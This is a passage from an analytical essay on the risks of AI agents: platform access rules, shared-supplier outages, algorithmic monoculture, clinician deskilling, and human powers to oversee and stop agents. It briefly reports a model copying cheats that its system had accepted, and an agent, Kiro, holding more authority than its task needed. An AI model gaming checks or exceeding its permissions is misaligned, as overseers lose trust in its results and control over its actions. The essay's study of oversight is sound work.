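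Such a system would meet Amazon's objections about hidden agents and stored passwords. It could also protect privacy on sites that let people browse anonymously, because an agent could prove that somebody had authorised it without revealing who. Combined with MCP, it would make it easier for a small developer to connect an agent to many shops.

However, the shop issues the key, so it can refuse to give one to a competitor's agent, charge a high price for it, or limit the key to part of the shop. An agent that works through the screen doesn't need a key, but a shop can still block it, as Muse's users found. Protocols also don't affect which products an agent recommends once it is inside. They make access safer where both companies want it, but if one of them doesn't, only competition or law can get it to agree.

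American competition law offers limited help against platforms that block agents. Pattison and colleagues point out that US courts generally recognise no duty to help a competitor, and a platform would rely on this in its defence. They think a legal challenge has a better chance if the platform blocks agents secretly, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers. Senator Mark Warner published a draft bill on agent access, the AI AGENT Act, in June 2026.

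### The Digital Markets Act

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA), adopted in 2022, already requires some platforms to open up to other companies. It applies to "gatekeepers", very large companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. The European Commission names the gatekeepers and lists the services the obligations cover. Its first list, from September 2023, included Amazon's marketplace, Google's Android and Apple's iOS, but no virtual assistants.

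The DMA's rules on shutting agents out depend on the kind of service. Under Article 6(7), a company with a listed operating system must give other companies free access to the features that its own services use. If Gemini can use an Android function, a rival agent has a claim to it too, although Google may take strictly necessary and proportionate steps to protect the system. This rule doesn't cover shops. Article 6(9) lets Amazon's customers authorise another company to receive their data continuously, so an agent could collect a customer's order history. But it doesn't entitle the agent to place orders, and the DMA contains no general duty to let agents buy things.

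The DMA could already cover agents that shut others out. It allows the Commission to list virtual assistants, which it defines broadly enough to include software that handles a user's request by giving access to other services. An agent that shops or books travel plausibly fits that definition. A service normally qualifies if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and its owner is large enough. If the Commission listed an agent, its owner would have to rank products on fair and transparent terms, and could not place its own above similar ones from competitors. Counting the agent's business users might be difficult, though, because an agent can send customers to a shop that has never signed up with it.

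The argument for going further and making large marketplaces admit outside agents is that an agent needs more than access to data to act for a user. Without such a duty, Amazon can reserve the most useful tasks in its shop for Rufus. Waiting is also risky, because customers who get used to the only agent that works may not switch when others become available.

Opponents can point out that the market is still changing quickly, and that the French competition authority recommended applying existing law fully before writing new rules. Giving every agent a right of access might also strengthen the wrong companies. Meta and Google could be the first to benefit from access to Amazon's shop, and they are gatekeepers themselves, with far more users than a small developer of agent advocates. If Gemini gained the right to shop everywhere, Google could decide which shops its users saw.

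Lawmakers could reduce that risk by giving the right of access only to agents that don't belong to gatekeepers, or by requiring a gatekeeper's agent to follow the ranking rules before it could claim access. A small developer's agent could then use Amazon's shop, and Google could not use the same right to steer customers towards its own services.

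## Does a system run from one place fail worse than one run from many?

A supplier that never abuses its position can still break down, and then all its customers lose their agents at the same time. Ten separate suppliers would have more breakdowns in total but would rarely all be down together. Comparing the two arrangements requires both the average number of failures and the chance that everything fails at once.

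### Ten firms

Suppose ten firms each have a 1% chance of losing their ordering system on any given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If all ten rent the system from one equally reliable supplier, the chance is 1%. The average is 0.1 firm failures a day in both cases. A specialist supplier may well be more reliable than ten small firms. One that failed a tenth as often would cut the average to 0.01, but all ten firms would still fail together on one day in a thousand.

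| | Ten independent systems | One shared supplier | One shared supplier, ten times more reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failures a day | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Chance that at least one firm fails | 9.6% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 10⁻²⁰ | 1% | 0.1% |

The best arrangement depends on how the harm grows with the number of firms that fail. If each failure hurts only that firm's customers, the reliable shared supplier does a tenth of the harm on average. But if customers can go to another firm when one is down, a single failure does little harm and a total failure does a great deal. Suppose the loss grows with the square of the number of firms that fail, so that it is 1 for one failure and 100 for ten. The average daily loss is then almost the same for independent systems (0.109) and the reliable supplier (0.100). If the loss grows with the cube, the averages are 0.128 and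 1, so independent systems are far better.

Sometimes one failure is enough to cause a disaster. If any of ten agents could open a dam's floodgates by mistake, ten independent agents would be the worst choice, because at least one would fail on nearly one day in ten.

The figure of 10⁻²⁰ is also far too small to believe, because ten firms with ten suppliers may still depend on the same power grid, internet provider or free software library. When several parts fail at once because they share a component, supplier or flaw, it is called a *common-cause failure*. Reliability engineers often estimate what share of each part's failures comes from such causes. If the share is 10%, the chance that all ten firms fail together is 10% of 1%, or 0.1%. That is the same as with the reliable shared supplier, and the firms with separate suppliers still have ten times as many failures on average.

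### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an outage on 19 and 20 October 2025 that began in DynamoDB, a database that many of its customers and its own services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the two kinds of program that kept the addresses for its Northern Virginia region up to date. A planner monitored the machines that share out traffic and regularly produced a new plan for the region. Three enactors, each in a separate group of data centres, picked up the latest plan and applied it. AWS used three so that updates would continue if one failed.

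The outage came from an unlucky sequence of events:

1. One enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, then met unusually long delays as it worked through the list of addresses.
2. The planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second enactor quickly applied one of them to every address.
3. The second enactor started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
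4. At the same time, the slow enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and wrote its old plan over the new one. Its check was out of date by then, and it did not repeat the check.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use. DynamoDB's record became empty, so programs that looked up its name got no address.
6. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state, which prevented every enactor from applying another plan. Engineers had to repair the record by hand.

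The record became empty at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers identified the cause within an hour and restored the record by 2:25 a.m., but the disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m. because a backlog had built up.

Much of the backlog involved the physical servers on which AWS runs its customers' virtual computers. A management program holds a temporary lease on each server and needed DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. As the leases ran out, the program could no longer start new virtual computers on those servers. When DynamoDB came back, the program had to set up so many leases at once that requests expired before it could finish them, and the repeat requests were added to the queue.

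The program could not catch up because requests expired while they waited. As a hypothetical example, if it could process 1,000 leases a minute and requests expired after five minutes, it could clear a queue of up to 5,000. With 50,000 in the queue, most requests would expire before their turn and go back in. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for it. They limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the program to empty its queues, which restored the leases by 5:28 a.m.

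Another backlog then delayed network settings for new virtual computers. Automatic health checks failed on working equipment, and the system took it out of service. At 9:36 a.m., engineers switched off the automatic removals.

### What carries over to agents

The planner and enactors were conventional automation, and AWS mentions no AI agents in its account. But agents could fail in the same way. Suppose an agent confirms at nine o'clock that 300 invoices are unpaid and reaches the last of them at eleven. If another agent has paid that invoice in the meantime, the first agent's check is out of date, just as the enactor's was. The first agent should check again as part of the payment. Rechecking matters more as agents take on longer tasks, because more can change between the check and the action.

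The three enactors protected AWS against a broken machine or a power cut in one group of data centres, but not against a flaw in the program that all three ran. The flaw could cause trouble only when at least two enactors were working at once. Three copies of one AI agent would have the same weakness.

Restoring normal service can also be harder than fixing the original fault. If ten thousand firms' purchasing agents lose the same supplier overnight, they may all retry at once and overload it. Agents can avoid this by waiting a random time before retrying, and suppliers can admit them gradually. AWS decided to limit how much capacity its health checks could remove at once. A similar cap on how much an agent can change in an hour would give people time to notice a mistake.

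AWS plans centrally within each region but runs the regions separately, and this separation contained much of the damage. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use them. But some users of Redshift, AWS's data analysis service, could not log in anywhere in the world for about an hour and a half, because Redshift relied on a service in Northern Virginia. A customer who knew only that AWS was the supplier could not have predicted either result.

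### When an agent supplier goes down

On 11 November 2026, users of OpenAI's Workspace Agents, part of ChatGPT, could not start new tasks. OpenAI classed this as a full outage in *Unable to start new Workspace Agent runs* (2026), and its updates gave no cause. The outage lasted 9 hours and 42 minutes, according to *OpenAI outage* (2026) by APIStatus.watch, which logs the company's notices. About two hours before the outage, OpenAI had announced a separate problem in *Elevated errors affecting logins, sign-ups, and ChatGPT features* (2026), but the notices do not link the two.

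Spreading work across several products from one supplier may not help much. Two days before the Workspace Agents outage, OpenAI's *Elevated Errors On API* (2026) listed 14 components with degraded performance at the same time, including the interfaces for agents, file storage and login. The interface for agents had errors again on 4 December, according to OpenAI's *Elevated error rates in the Agents API* (2026).

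Average reliability is a poor guide to such events. OpenAI's status page has listed an uptime of 99.55% for ChatGPT's agent. Over 90 days, the missing 0.45% comes to 9.7 hours. That could mean six and a half minutes every day, which would hardly affect a warehouse, or one outage as long as the one in November, which could make the warehouse lose a day's orders. APIStatus.watch counted 61 OpenAI incidents in 90 days, 10 of them major or critical, with a typical length of 1 hour 34 minutes.

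These figures do not show that firms would do better running their own models. A retailer that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would have breakdowns too, and no public website would log them. But its competitors' agents would usually keep working during those breakdowns.

### The outages of November 2026

Several large American organisations had serious technical failures within about a week in November 2026. The explanations below are the organisations' own, as reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) and *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026).

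| Date | Organisation | What failed | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Email and other office services | A hidden software defect, extra traffic and reduced capacity |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Communications, which grounded flights for over four hours | A flood of network traffic that destabilised old equipment |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Bank transfers | An internal software bug |
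| 16 November | United Airlines | Departures | A "technology problem", with no details |
| 17 November | Apple | App Store and other services | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | A classified network | Maintenance |

None of these organisations blamed an AI agent, and Microsoft ruled out "AI / agents" as the cause. The Trump administration said there was no sign that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them. But Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, suggested that AI systems able to write and change code might be contributing. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the outages had "nothing to do with shipping code with AI".

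A third explanation is that AI contributed indirectly, by finding security flaws faster than organisations could safely fix them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* that the NSA and some banks hold this view. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said publicly that the NSA's network had failed to restart properly after such a repair. The repairs followed an October alert about flaws that AI had helped to find in PHP, a programming language behind many websites.

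Rushed repairs could cause failures at many organisations in a short time, even if the organisations have no direct link to each other. Suppose each update has a one in 500 chance of taking a service down. An organisation that makes 10 updates in a month has about a 2% chance of an outage, and one that makes 50 has nearly a 10% chance. If a flaw in shared software forces thousands of organisations to rush out extra updates in the same month, the risk of an outage rises for all of them.

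The evidence for this explanation is good for the NSA but much weaker for the others. Microsoft traced its defect to a network fix that it began installing over the summer, before the PHP alert, and has not said what the fix was for. Chance may also explain part of the pattern. Downdetector, a website where users report problems, received nearly 6 million American reports in the week to 16 November, the most in a year, but the previous 30 days had only three major outages, fewer than the typical five.

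Microsoft's outage is a clear example of a cascade. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), planned maintenance had reduced the capacity of the email system's gateways, which were also carrying extra traffic from Teams when the busiest part of the North American day began. The gateways could normally have handled these conditions together, but because of a defect, some stopped responding, and the system automatically moved their traffic to others.

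If ten gateways can each handle 100 units of traffic and each carries 80, losing one raises the load on each of the others to 89. Losing a second raises it to 100, and losing a third raises it to 114, more than any of them can handle. The rest then fail as well, even if nothing else is wrong with them.

### When everyone uses the same model

Agents can also cause trouble together while they are all online. In a monoculture, such as when farmers all plant the same variety of wheat, one disease can destroy every field. Similarly, in an *algorithmic monoculture*, many organisations rely on the same algorithm to make decisions. This can happen without a central planner, as with the ten thousand firms in the first section whose purchasing agents came from one supplier.

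Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a monoculture can make decisions worse even without disease. Their model concerns hiring. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, one excellent and two ordinary. The firms choose in random order, and the second picks from the two who remain. Recruiters at each firm would rank the candidates separately, while a shared algorithm would give both firms the same ranking.

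| Where the excellent candidate is ranked | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a firm's own recruiters | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| By the algorithm | 70% | 5% | 25% |

The algorithm is clearly more accurate than the recruiters. But if both firms use it, they hire its top two choices, and one of those is the excellent candidate 75% of the time. If both rely on their own recruiters, the first firm picks the excellent candidate 50% of the time. When it misses, the second firm's recruiters independently assess the remaining two candidates and pick the excellent one 62.5% of the time. Together, the two firms hire the excellent candidate 81% of the time.

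Neither firm has a reason to give up the algorithm. Switching from recruiters to the algorithm raises a firm's chance of getting the excellent candidate from 41% to 53% if its rival uses recruiters, and from 34% to 37.5% if its rival already uses the algorithm. As with Pigou's roads, each firm does what is best for itself, and both end up worse off than if they had both used recruiters.

A sufficiently accurate algorithm would still beat the recruiters, so better models reduce this problem, though they may not remove it soon. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies developed them. A firm that uses one leading model to check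 another's work therefore gets a less independent check than it might think.

However, different models share some kinds of mistakes more than others. In Vaid's experiments, one OpenAI model usually copied cheats that the system had accepted, while Claude Opus 5.5 did not. A mixed team would probably have stopped some of that cheating.

### Systems tuned to the wrong shock

Failures can also come from optimisation itself. *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (Carlson and Doyle, 1999) studies systems that a designer or evolution has tuned to cope with particular disturbances. They perform very well under the conditions they were tuned for, but show "hypersensitivity to design flaws and unanticipated perturbations".

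One of their examples is a forest where fires start more often in some places than in others. In a simpler version, a plantation has 100 rows of trees and its owner can afford four firebreaks. A spark burns the whole section it lands in. A road runs along one side, so 90% of sparks land in the nearest 10 rows and the rest land evenly across the other 90.

Four evenly spaced firebreaks divide 100 rows into five sections of 20, so each fire burns 20 rows. Most sparks come from a road beside the first row. If the owner instead puts the breaks after rows 5, 10, 40 and 70, most fires burn only 5 rows and the average loss falls to 7.5. But if the council then replaces the road with one on the far side, most sparks land in a section of 30 rows and the average loss rises to almost 30. With evenly spaced breaks, it would have stayed at 20.

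A central optimiser could put a whole supply chain in the same position. It might remove spare stock from every warehouse because the records show that deliveries from one port are never late, leaving no reserve if a strike closes the port. Better optimisation against the same records would make this worse. The remedy is to test the plan against shocks missing from the records, or require a minimum reserve, as the bus company did with maintenance.

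Decentralisation does not guarantee spare stock, because separate firms that use the same forecast and face the same pressure to cut costs may all remove it. They may also refuse to pay for reserves that would mostly benefit others, whereas a central operator that bears the cost of the whole chain's failure has a reason to pay. But separate firms are likely to guess differently about the next shock, so some of them will have spare stock in the right place.

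### Cascades without a centre

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 took place in a market where thousands of traders made their own decisions. American share prices fell sharply within minutes and soon recovered most of the loss. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the staff of two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, found that a large investor had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

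High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster. Because it aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume, its own sales would be enough to make it sell more in the next minute if each contract it sold changed hands more than about 11 times. Trading was heavy, but hardly anyone was willing to hold the contracts. In one 14-second period, high-speed traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts but together bought only about 200 more than they sold.

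The futures exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The exchange disputed how much the selling program had mattered, and US prosecutors later charged a London trader with placing fake orders that contributed to the fall. In every account, independent programs caused a cascade that none of their owners intended, and a central rule helped stop it. The bullwhip effect is a similar but slower cascade.

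Dispersed systems have no single component whose failure stops everything at once. A failure can still spread through them if their parts react to one another quickly and in the same direction. A central controller can prevent some of these cascades because it can monitor the parts' combined activity and slow them all down. But an AWS-style flaw in that controller would also affect every part, so the limits that stop a cascade should not depend on the controller they are meant to restrain.

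### Backup suppliers

The obvious protection against a supplier's failure is a second supplier. Suppose a retailer's main agent supplier and its backup each fail on 1% of days.

| Arrangement | Days without a working agent |
|---|---|
| One supplier | 1% |
| Independent backup that always takes over | 0.01% |
| The same backup, if 10% of failures have a cause that affects both suppliers | 0.11% |
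| The same, if taking over also fails one time in ten | 0.20% |

In the last row, the backup still prevents four in five of the lost days, but most of its theoretical benefit has gone. The retailer also can't easily find out which row applies to it. For example, Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use a data centre. SpaceX also develops Grok. A retailer that used Anthropic's Claude and kept Grok in reserve would have two different models, but SpaceX would provide some of the computing behind both.

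A backup supplier may also lack enough capacity. If all the customers of a supplier with 60% of the market moved to one with 30%, the second supplier's load would triple. Many firms may be counting on the same spare capacity, so those that need a guarantee would have to reserve capacity and pay for it in advance.

A backup can also fail to take over because the faulty system is still responding. During the October 2025 outage, AWS's customer support site moved to another region as planned. Its designers had also set it to bypass a service holding account data if that service stopped responding. The service responded with invalid data instead, and the site locked out legitimate customers. Similarly, an agent that places bad orders still responds promptly, so a backup that waits for it to stop responding would never start. The retailer therefore also needs limits on what counts as a plausible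 order.

For routine work, a standard ordering formula like the one Baek and colleagues tested may be a better backup than another AI agent. It would probably reduce daily profit somewhat, but it can run on a computer in the warehouse and shares no flaws with a language model. That computer would need a recent copy of the stock figures, in case the cloud that holds the originals is also down. Staff could also do some tasks by hand if they still know how.

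Using different models side by side protects against shared mistakes as well as outages, but the retailer has to test and secure each model, and a thief may need to break into only one to reach the payment system. Diversity is therefore most useful where all the agents failing together would be far worse than one failing, and least useful where a single failure is already a disaster.

### Rules for critical suppliers

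A retailer sees only its own suppliers, so it can't know how many competitors depend on the same ones. Financial regulators have started to collect that information for their own industry. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, consider whether they depend too heavily on any one of them, and plan how to leave those that support important functions.

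DORA also lets European supervisors designate a supplier as critical, based on how badly its failure would disrupt the financial system, which institutions rely on it and how easily they could replace it. Supervisors can then inspect the supplier, demand information and recommend changes. Their recommendations aren't binding, but they can fine a supplier that refuses to cooperate with an investigation. As a last resort, national authorities can require financial firms to suspend or end their use of the supplier, which might cause the disruption the rules are meant to prevent.

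Britain has had a similar scheme since January 2025, under which the Treasury decides which suppliers to designate. A year later, a parliamentary committee criticised the Treasury for not having designated any.

The first European list, from November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Supervisors update the list every year and could add an agent supplier if enough banks came to depend on its agents. Until then, they can question a bank about its agents but have much less power over the company that supplies them. The rules don't protect companies outside finance, such as a warehouse chain or a power company, even if they rent their agents from the same supplier as the banks.

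## Can people still correct or stop the system?

An order to stop using a supplier's agents helps only if the customer can do the work without them. A player can turn off a chess program without harming anyone, but homes still need electricity after a grid operator turns off its controller. People control a system like the grid controller through four separate powers, and they can keep one while losing the others.

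### Four powers

Suppose a regional grid operator has an agent that sets the output of 60 power stations every five minutes to meet demand at the lowest cost.

- *Seeing what the system does.* Control-room staff can follow each instruction, the flow on each line and the reasons the agent gives.
- *Overruling one action.* They can cancel an order to shut down a gas plant.
- *Changing the goal.* They can make the agent keep more spare capacity, even though that costs more.
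- *Running the service without it.* They can balance supply and demand by other means for as long as the agent is off.

Software can produce screens and records for almost nothing, so it is easy to let people see what the system is doing. But seeing it doesn't ensure that they can still correct or stop it. Staff who have five minutes to check 60 instructions have five seconds for each, so they will overrule only the most obvious mistakes.

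Overruling an action also doesn't change the agent's objective. If the objective puts too little value on spare capacity, the agent may order a gas plant to shut down again five minutes after staff cancel the first order, and they could have to cancel it 288 times a day. Changing the objective would be a lasting fix, but the operator's contract may allow only the supplier to do that.

An operator with the first three powers may still have nobody left who has balanced the grid by hand. Its staff would hesitate to turn off an agent they knew was making mistakes, because a blackout could be worse than a bad plan. The fourth power therefore makes the others easier to use, and it also helps the operator negotiate when the supplier raises its prices. AWS's engineers had this power in October 2025, when they repaired a database address by hand after the automatic system stopped working.

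### The ironies of automation

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why the fourth power tends to decay. She wrote about industrial plants, where designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to people. The operators have to watch the automatic system and take over when it can't cope. Those occasions are rare and difficult, and the operators have less practice than before because the system now does the ordinary work.

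Suppose ten grid controllers used to deal with 200 difficult situations a year, or 20 each. If an agent handles all but two a year, each controller faces one about every five years. If a better agent leaves only one every two years, each controller faces one about every 20 years. As the agent improves, failures become rarer, but the staff are less ready for those that remain because they get less practice.

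Bainbridge identified other difficulties. An operator who takes over in an emergency has to work out the plant's current state under pressure, whereas someone who had been running it by hand all morning would already know it. People also can't watch a screen closely for much more than half an hour if hardly anything happens on it. And if a company automated a decision because the machine makes it better than the operator does, the operator is poorly placed to judge when the machine is wrong.

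In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator, though nobody can simulate a fault they haven't imagined. She also warned that the first people to supervise an automatic system rely on skills from their years of manual work, which their successors won't have. A company could therefore automate successfully for a decade and discover the problem only when its older staff retire.

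### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

Some of the best evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy. A doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination.

Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere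 from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, before (0.062 per examination) and after (0.063). The study therefore found no evidence that the doctors missed more of them, but these growths were too rare for it to detect a small difference.

The comparison between the two periods was not randomised, and the later patients were slightly younger and more often male. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a clear fall, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that other differences between the patients could remain. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that case mix or the season could explain part of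 the change.

A later trial in Norway found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The team measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

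| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The tool helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse after using the tool than before, once the analysis allowed for differences between patients. But six of the 13 doctors did worse at the end than at the start.

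The two studies may be compatible. The Norwegian result for the experienced doctors is consistent with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so it can't rule out a smaller decline than the Polish study found. The Norwegian study's measure also leaves out the smallest polyps. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any harm may fade after doctors stop using the tool.

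The Polish result is also hard to explain by lack of practice alone. The doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average, and they worked without the tool in nearly half of the examinations that Budzyń and colleagues counted after it was introduced. If the decline was real, they had more likely changed how they looked at the screen than forgotten how to find adenomas. In one experiment that Pedersen and colleagues cite, doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking it. Regular manual work may therefore protect a skill without restoring the attention that goes with it.

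The evidence is also mixed for people who learn with AI from the start. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who learned with AI later scored better on measures of quality than those who learned without it. The study included only six doctors, so individual differences could account for much of the result.

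A loss of skill can be worth accepting if the tool is nearly always available. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If that gain and the Polish loss of 6 points both applied to one clinic, it would find adenomas in more patients overall as long as it used AI for more than about 43% of its patients. But on a day when the tool failed, it would find adenomas in fewer patients than a clinic that had never used AI.

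The colonoscopy tools only mark a screen, and the doctor still performs the whole examination. An agent that runs a power grid or a warehouse takes over far more of the work, so its supervisors could lose more skill than the colonoscopists did. Nobody has yet measured skill loss among such supervisors as carefully.

### What regulators ask of utilities

New York's utility regulator, the Public Service Commission, opened an inquiry on 17 September 2026 into how electric, gas and water companies use AI. The companies had 60 days to list every use of AI and disclose the policies and procedures that govern it, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The commission will check those procedures against widely accepted frameworks. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that the companies must say what kind of model each system uses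 and report twice a year, and describes the requirement as one of the first of its kind in the United States.

The commission defines an AI system broadly enough to include old forecasting software as well as agents. Current uses include predicting outages, looking for overgrown trees in drone photographs and answering customers. These tasks are much more modest than running a grid, so the commission is raising its concerns early. Those concerns include invented answers, wrong settings, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness".

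An inventory mainly protects the first power, by letting the regulator see where utilities depend on AI. A company could file a complete inventory without ever having tried to work with the software off. The regulator would learn more about the fourth power if companies also had to report how long they could provide the service without each system, and when they last tried.

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone is protecting it against the risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, which has exposed them to cyberattacks ever since. They expect AI to gradually replace workers, leaving people fewer chances to intervene in time or reverse course.

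Their main recommendation is that governments and companies should now apply established methods for making new technology resilient, while investors are investing heavily in AI, because correcting mistakes could become prohibitively expensive once operators have built their systems around AI. This is plausible, since a grid operator whose control room staff can still balance the grid by hand can maintain that skill for far less money than it would need to rebuild it later.

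Pendleton and colleagues also point out that AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications, while the companies that provide these increasingly need AI. This matters most after a blackout. If an operator's plan for restoring power relies on an agent in a distant data centre, the plan fails when the blackout has cut the connection, even if the data centre has its own generators.

### When the agents belong to several organisations

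A utility owns its control room, but when agents from several companies work together, no company holds all four powers over the whole system. Reid and colleagues divide these systems into three tiers, based on which rules any two interacting agents are certain to share.

| Tier | Shared rules | What one company can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | The whole system |
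| Federated governance | Several organisations accept a common set of rules | Its own agents, and others only as the rules allow |
| Open environment | None, apart from standards that participants adopt voluntarily | Only its own agents |

The swimwear retailer is in the first tier when its stock agent talks to its payments agent. It enters the second if it joins a marketplace that sets rules for every member's agents, and the third if its agent negotiates with strangers on the open internet. Reid and colleagues stress that a company's own decisions about where to use agents determine which tier it enters. The retailer can therefore keep more control by staying in a lower tier, though it may miss some good deals.

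Responsibility becomes harder to assign with each tier. Suppose the retailer's agent cancels an order for 500 pairs of goggles and immediately places a corrected one. The supplier's agent receives the two messages in the wrong order, treats the corrected order as an additional one and asks a haulier's agent for an urgent delivery. The haulier's agent hires another truck at triple the usual price. Each agent followed its own company's rules, and each company has records of only its own part.

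Within a single company, an investigator could read all three records and change whichever agent was easiest to fix. When three companies are involved, each has a reason to blame the others and may refuse to share records that contain prices or customer data. Reid and colleagues add that some failures arise from how the agents interact, so no single agent is at fault. Agents may also create other agents for part of a task and shut them down afterwards, so the one that made a decision may no longer exist when somebody asks about it. The threat of dismissal or legal liability makes employees careful, but it doesn't deter software.

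Reid and colleagues therefore want every agent to have a responsible party whom others can identify and hold to account. That settles who answers for each agent, but the companies still have to agree in advance on shared records and on how to divide losses. Many current systems avoid the problem by having one agent pass a customer's whole request to a specialist agent and then stop, so that only one is active at a time and the handover is easy to trace.

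### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Accountability after the event may not be enough if an agent can do serious harm before anyone intervenes. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, argues that the more control people hand over to an agent, the greater the risks to them. Mitchell and colleagues are most concerned about agents that can write and run their own code outside any limits people have set. They find less autonomous systems easier to justify because people keep some control over them.

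The argument for requiring human approval is strongest where an agent's possible actions are open-ended. A company can test a tool that has ten commands, but it can't test every program that an agent might write. A person who must approve each new kind of action can catch a dangerous one that the company didn't test for.

The need for human approval is weaker where a system's task is narrow. The equipment that disconnects a damaged power line must act too quickly for anyone to approve it first, but it is safe to run without supervision because it can do only one thing. A wide range of possible actions is therefore more worrying than speed or independence.

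Another approach is to limit agents' authority. Pattison and colleagues propose a delegation principle for online services, under which an authenticated agent exercises only rights that its user already has. The user could also set narrower limits, for example by letting a shopping agent choose between sellers but not open a new line of credit.

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on agent security, develops a similar idea, which it calls bounded delegation. Bounded delegation separates actions that an ordinary list of permissions might lump together. Recommending a change to a firewall requires less authority than making the change, and drafting a safety-critical update requires less than releasing it to patients. The paper also proposes that an agent's authority should shrink as the evidence for its decisions weakens. For example, a grid agent whose sensors gave conflicting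 readings might lose the right to shut down a power station but still be allowed to suggest it.

These limits are useful only if somebody can find and check them. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) observe that developers often bury such decisions in prompts and software settings. They propose that teams write two documents before building an agent. The first justifies using an agent instead of something simpler. The second sets out, among other things, what the agent may do at each level of authority and how control returns to people.

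The two approaches differ less than they seem to, since an agent with firm limits is not fully autonomous in Mitchell and colleagues' sense. But the limits may not last. A company that has had no trouble for a year will be tempted to widen an agent's permissions, and each small step may look reasonable. The dispute over Kiro's permissions shows how an agent can end up with more authority than its task needs, whoever is to blame. Bounded delegation is the more practical approach for most business tasks, but it requires someone who reviews the limits and has the power to tighten them again.

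### Comparing the safeguards

Four common safeguards differ in what they cost and which powers they protect.

| Safeguard | Main cost | Power it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Staged authority, where an agent first drafts, then acts with approval, then acts alone | Staff time and slower decisions | Seeing and overruling |
| Limits on the size or number of actions | Low, but a limit can block a useful action in an emergency | Overruling, by leaving time to intervene |
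| Manual drills | Staff time and worse results during the drill | Running without the agent |
| Tested fallbacks, such as a simple ordering formula | Building, maintaining and testing a second system | Running without the agent |

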